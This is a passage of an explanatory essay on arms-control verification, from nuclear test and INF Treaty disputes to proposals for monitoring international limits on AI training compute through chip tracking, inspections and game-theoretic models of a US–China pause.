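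A protocol signed in 1990 let each side measure the other's larger tests at the test site or with seismic stations inside the other's country, and the treaty came into force that December. The protocol did not settle who had been right about the earlier tests. The episode also does not prove that better measurement ended the dispute, because relations between the two countries were improving quickly at the time. Measuring at the test site meant letting foreign scientists work next to a nuclear weapon at a secret location, which would have been much harder to arrange in 1980.

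### Two accusations without a joint test

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile did not end that way. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the United States thought Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and had then deployed it on mobile ones. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, but not if Russia then put the same missile on a mobile land launcher. Russia replied that the missile in the long-range tests was a different one.

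Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had ended in 2001, and the treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range was vague. The United States and Russia did not discuss the alleged Russian violation in the treaty's commission until late 2016, and the United States did not publicly name the missile it believed broke the treaty until late 2017. It never gave its evidence to Russia or the public, though it shared some with allies. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including that American land-based missile-defence launchers could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty ended in August 2019. Podvig and Woolf think that the evidence was probably convincing but that neither government was committed enough to the treaty to save it.

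In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling it to hide it from seismographs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which runs a worldwide network of sensors, said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. It later said one station had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but that it could not determine their cause from those data alone. China denied the accusation.

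The organisation says its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so a lack of detection is only weak evidence against a smaller or muffled one. If the network had only a 10% chance of detecting such a test, someone who thought a test was 20% likely should still think it about 18% likely after the network found nothing. Inspectors could search the site for other evidence, but the test-ban treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and too few of the required countries have ratified it.

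### How much cheating matters

No monitor catches everything, so negotiators have to decide which violations it must catch. From the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union designed their treaties so that each could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond. The IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium follows the same idea. Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty's inspections gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

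SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from a 1985 book on verification, argues that the more a violation matters militarily, the harder it is to hide. It dismisses as absurd a scenario in which the Soviet Union secretly stores 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking sheds, because so many people would have to keep the secret for so long. A rough calculation supports the argument. If each hidden missile independently had a 1% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of discovering at least one would be over 99% with 500 missiles but only about 10% with ten.

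Critics of the standard worried about small violations. Some American opponents of arms control thought the Soviet Union deliberately chose small, ambiguous ones because no president would want to endanger a treaty over them. A state that gets away with several may go on to larger ones. The standard also becomes harder to meet as arsenals shrink, because ten hidden missiles matter far more when each side has promised to have none than when each has thousands.

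Governments have not consistently followed the standard when they found a violation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The radar had little military value, but the United States pressed the issue for years until the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it. A 1991 treaty prohibited adding warheads to existing missiles, but in 2007 Russia tested a multiple-warhead version of one and called it a new type. This allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of extra warheads, but the United States did not object. The two sides agreed that Russia would attach a red box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell it apart from the old one. Podvig and Woolf think both outcomes depended mainly on whether the two governments wanted to preserve the wider relationship.

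A violation need not end cooperation. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was still going on.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so both governments were already relying mainly on their own intelligence when the treaty expired.

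The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers from space, as they did under SALT I, so they could monitor a new limit on launchers with little cooperation. But satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so inspectors used to check this by examining missiles they chose themselves. A new limit on warheads would probably require both countries to readmit inspectors to their missile bases.

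## Limits on AI computing power

Satellites can find large data centres, as they can missile silos, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. The same machines might be training a powerful new AI model, answering customers' questions or helping to design a drug. An agreement to limit or pause the development of advanced AI would therefore need monitoring inside buildings that hold some of companies' and governments' most valuable secrets.

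### Why the proposals focus on chips

Training an AI model involves an enormous number of calculations on text and other data. The result is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are the easiest of a developer's inputs to track without intruding on everything else, because electricity has many other uses and algorithms and data take up very little space. Chips also come from a narrow supply chain. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and rough location of computing power among the things that states can verify now or soon.

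A large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished, as Mark Daley, a Canadian professor and university AI officer, points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks. Evidence found after the developer has copied the finished model comes too late to serve as a warning.

The proposals differ in how much they would restrict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations in a training run. Daley examines a milder rule, under which each side declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, so that neither is surprised.

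Computing power is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. If better algorithms halved the calculations needed for a given model every year, then after two years a cap of 100 units would allow a model that once needed 400. Developers can also improve a model's answers without a new training run by letting it compute for longer when it responds. Baker and colleagues doubt that any rule could hold back a given capability for ever, but they see monitoring as a way to oversee the newest models while governments prepare defences.

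### Four checks and the weakest one

Writers on AI usually use "verification" to mean the whole process, including gathering information. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, everyone who owns or uses a large number of AI chips declares their chips and what they do with them. Inspectors then guard against four kinds of violation.

| Possible violation | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| A developer lies about how it made a model | Re-run part of the declared work and compare the results |
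| The declaration is true, but the model breaks the rules | Test the model, its data and its code |
| A declared data centre does undeclared work | Account for the time of all its chips |
| Somebody has undeclared chips | Track chips from the factory, and use intelligence and whistleblowers |

Inspectors have to account for chips' time precisely. Suppose the rules forbid undeclared runs of 10.8 million chip-hours or more, the equivalent of 5,000 chips working for 90 days. A country with 200,000 declared chips has 432 million chip-hours available over the same period. If inspectors can account for them only to within 5%, the missing 21.6 million could hide two forbidden runs. To rule out even one, the error must be below 2.5%, and it must shrink further as the country adds chips.

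A party that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Suppose the four checks would catch their violations 90%, 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. The whole regime then has about a 30% chance of catching a cheat who plans carefully, and improving one of the 90% checks to 99% does nothing to deter that cheat. Baker and colleagues mention two exceptions. A cheat may choose a different violation if the one hardest to catch is expensive, and it may combine small violations that no single check would detect.

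Having several independent ways to make each check helps with this problem. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They don't estimate how often each layer would work, so these numbers are invented. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of catching a violation and a 2% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent.

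| Rule for accusing | Hit probability | False alarm probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer only | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Any one of six layers | 88% | 11% | 8 |
| At least two of six layers | 58% | 0.6% | 102 |

Extra layers of monitoring therefore help most if the parties also agree how many must sound an alarm before anyone makes an accusation. They help less if they share a flaw, as they might if one company made much of the equipment.

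The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that controls its staff. States will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve many problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly find, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that most of the methods are years from ready, but they think inspectors with physical access could often replace them.

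### Locating chips and trusting them

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips as well as searching for secret data centres, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. These inspections could start immediately, but the host country would have to let the inspectors in.

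Alternatively, a server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. This shows roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing. A slow reply might mean only that the network is busy, so treating every slow reply as a violation would cause false alarms. The reply also proves nothing if somebody has tampered with the chip.

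Some researchers want to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could check what the chip is doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss how rival states could come to trust such a device. If one country designed it, the others would suspect a hidden weakness. The rivals could instead design it together and justify every choice to one another. They could also fit two processors, one from each side, and have the device lock itself if their results differ.

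Factories would need monitoring as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 5,000 sabotaged devices the chance would be over 99%, but with 100 it would be under 10%. Sampling therefore protects much better against secret training, which takes thousands of chips, than against the theft of a finished model, which might take only one.

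### Two rivals agree to pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks whether monitoring that detects some violations would be enough for two rival countries to keep a pause. Under the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. Each can comply or advance in secret, and each values the possible outcomes as follows.

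| | Other side pauses | Other side advances |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| **You advance** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

The table is another prisoner's dilemma, and Gan builds its values from assumptions about what governments want and fear. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one advances. The risk of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

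Monitoring changes this if the other side can respond in time. A country that finds its rival cheating can end its own pause, which leaves both in a race worth 1 to each. The threat is credible because continuing to pause alone is worth only 0.6. Undetected cheating raises the cheat's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, but being caught in time reduces that 3.2 to 1, a loss of 2.2. In the notation of the earlier examples, g is 0.7, F is 2.2 and the false alarm probability is zero, so the hit probability must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%, to deter cheating.

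The response window, w, is the number of months within which a finding still helps. If a secret advance produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month, the chance of at least one within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Setting this to the required level gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

With Gan's values, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average.

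Each country must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. In Gan's example, each pays 27 × m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a mutual pause rather than a race. The required monitoring costs each country 0.86, so they can agree.

A secret advance that began under this agreement would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement deters it only because cheating is, on average, no better than complying. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching its rival in time would need about six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2. Either country would pay at most 1.5, which gives a 49% chance. An official who insisted on "high confidence" would therefore reject an agreement that, in the model, both sides would keep.

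### Why the window shrinks

For the follower, w is the time it would need to overtake a leader that stands still. This is 12 months at the start of the pause, even though the follower is only six months behind. Gan assumes that most of the follower's progress comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model computing power doubles every six months. After two years of an honest pause, the follower is as far behind as before but has 16 times the computing power. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research would run four times as fast. If it started cheating then, it would overtake the leader in under six months. The monitors would have half as long to notice, so they would need to produce findings twice as often.

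| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, adequate monitoring is still possible but costs more than the agreement is worth.

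If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold for as long as the model applies, which is through month 31.8. A follower that started cheating after that could not overtake the leader before Gan's 36-month pause ended.

### How far the date moves

Gan describes all these values as illustrative and says that no evidence guides those placed on survival and control. Changing one assumption at a time shows that the date of 18.9 months is too sensitive to the assumptions to be relied on much.

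| Change to the example | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
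| Both sides also do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

The result for equal computing power is the most discouraging, because arms control usually involves agreements between near equals. A follower that is six months behind, has the same computing power as the leader and relies on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. But an agreement between the two could begin if the monitoring cost were halved.

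A higher risk of catastrophe can make cheating harder to deter. Gan's wider scenario gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if the two countries race from the start, twice the risk in the example. If governments believed that figure, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the agreement could work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

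Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The follower is therefore as tempted to cheat as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The direction of the change seems more robust. In every version Gan tests that has a positive window, the window is shorter after two years than at the start. Negotiators could plan for this by scheduling more inspections in later years or ending the pause earlier.

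### False findings and arguments

Every finding in Gan's model is true, and both countries see it. Gan notes that false findings and private evidence would need a richer model, but a simple extension can illustrate the effect of false findings. If they occur at random, whatever either side is doing, and each one sets off the race, they reduce the gains from complying and from cheating in the same proportion. Deterrence therefore requires the same amount of monitoring, but the agreement is worth less, so the countries will give up less for it.

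| Chance that a false finding ends an honest agreement | Shortest workable window | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 10% | 7.7 months | About month 16 |
| 20% | 8.6 months | About month 12 |
| Over 43% | Over 12 months | Never starts |

Chances like these are plausible. If honest conduct produced false findings a tenth as often as cheating produced true ones, a 36-month pause would have about an 11% chance of at least one false finding, even at the lowest monitoring rate in the example. More monitoring later in the pause would raise that chance.

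The extension assumes that the countries respond to any finding by abandoning the pause. This is the harshest response and, as with the river factories, the one that makes false alarms most harmful. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of milder steps for ambiguous evidence. A country could ask for an explanation, investigate one site, demand closer monitoring there, ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips in question or impose a partial penalty.

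Each step uses up part of the response window, though. In the model, a two-month argument about what a reading means has the same effect as a two-month delay in restarting. Either one moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The United States and Russia took more than two years to bring the accusation about the 9M729 missile before their treaty's commission. A dispute that slow would outlast every window in the example, and the cheater would have a reason to prolong it. The agreement would therefore need a deadline for explanations.

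A country that learns of a secret training run from a spy may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the source. If it then ends its own pause, this may look like unprovoked cheating, as retaliation did between the factories with private tests.

### What inspections would give away

Gan's cost of monitoring covers only resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections also help an enemy by revealing secrets. If each country valued the secrets it expected to lose as highly as those resources, monitoring would in effect cost twice as much, and the agreement in the example could not start.

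According to Daley, an inspector checking that a training run stayed below a limit might see the number of chips, their connections and their workload. These could show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even from a series of reports marked only "compliant", an analyst with satellite images and hiring records could infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments. AI makes such inferences easier, so a country also has to consider what a rival may learn from today's records using future software.

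Leaks would also shorten the response window. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time depends on how quickly it absorbs the leader's ideas, and halving that speed lengthens the time from 12 months to 14.9. If inspectors carried the leader's methods home, the follower would catch up sooner, and the agreement would need more monitoring just when monitoring had become riskier.

Baker and colleagues think technology can provide evidence of compliance without revealing secrets. Some chips already have a feature, Confidential Computing, that can run an agreed test on a model without showing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. The program then releases only a result, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could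 break the existing versions, which is a bigger problem when the attacker is a government.

A list of data centres is less sensitive than a model's weights. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. An agreement could therefore start by covering where chips are and, as monitoring technology improves, extend to how they are used.

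Daley is more sceptical, because the problems make each other worse. A country that fears leaks will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter standards, which require more access. So a better monitor can make agreement harder. Daley's main proposals, which would slow this cycle but not end it, are to test what each method leaks as well as what it detects, and to have a jointly trusted panel study possible weaknesses so that opponents can't present every imaginable evasion as fatal.

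Daley also doubts that a leader would accept any monitoring if it expected its lead to become a lasting monopoly. Gan's numbers support this. If an unanswered advance were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the required detection probability would rise from 32% to 50%, slightly more than the countries would pay for, and the agreement could not start. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on whether governments believe a few months' lead would be decisive.

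### Plan A

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group calls Plan A. Published in July 2026, it describes a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) until 2040. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at audited sites.

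Supporters argue that hiding enough chips would be very hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most AI chips sit in huge data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and that inspectors could trace most of the rest through the makers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, in another sympathetic account, estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost under $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If they are right, secrecy would be a much greater obstacle to monitoring than cost.

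The remaining 1.5% of chips could still matter. The follower in Gan's main example does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce, yet it overtakes a paused leader in a year because it learns so much from the leader's work. A hidden project that controlled all the missing chips could be in a similar position, and Plan A might help it by making AI research public. Supporters reply that a hidden project could not keep pace with the open ones. This is persuasive while the open projects are still advancing, but less so during a five-year pause.

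Chip tracking would help keep Gan's window from shrinking, an advantage its supporters could emphasize more. The window shrinks only because the cheat's computing power keeps growing. If inspectors controlled all new chip production, a hidden project would be limited to a fixed stock of old chips and would need as long to catch up in the fourth year of the pause as in the first. A country could still divert its declared chips, but inspectors are better placed to detect that.

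Other critics doubt that the plan is politically workable. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group aimed for careful analysis, not persuasion, and that others might make it more compelling. An online response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the plan's openness about how companies train AI but objects that the deal contains no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap when evidence is disputed, because somebody has to decide before the response window closes whether an unexplained reading is a violation.

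The supporters' best argument is that the possible benefit is large. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing advanced AI can end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, even a 24-month pause leaves the chance at 79%, compared with 99% in a race.

### Chip tracking in late 2026

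The monitoring closest to these proposals is used to enforce American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China. According to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, large-scale smuggling undermines these controls.

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require some means of location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, but this year's was not yet law.

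The Chip Security Act leaves much to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026) notes in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that the version a House committee passed in March made on-site audits only one of several permitted methods and called for "periodic" audits, not random ones. People who know the date of a check can prepare for it, as English sewage sampling and American air monitors showed. The March version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

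Companies have disputed whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chipmaker Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not comment.

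On 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply. Like the auditors in Gujarat before the reform, Nvidia has a commercial reason not to find fault with its customers, so the inspections that American officials carry out with the software's help are an important safeguard.

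In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips should not have "kill switches", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). Such switches could enforce rules by letting somebody disable chips remotely. An agreement could avoid Nvidia's objection by using chips only to supply evidence and leaving the response to governments.

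A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where the chips were legal. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). These measures cover the location of chips and the identity of customers, but not the calculations they run. They are also one-sided, since China does not inspect American data centres.

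The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress recommended that the United States use this dialogue to prepare verification measures. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Daley suggests that scientists on both sides start joint tests before their governments negotiate any limits. An international group of experts did this for the nuclear test ban, and its methods became part of the treaty's monitoring system, but the work took two decades.
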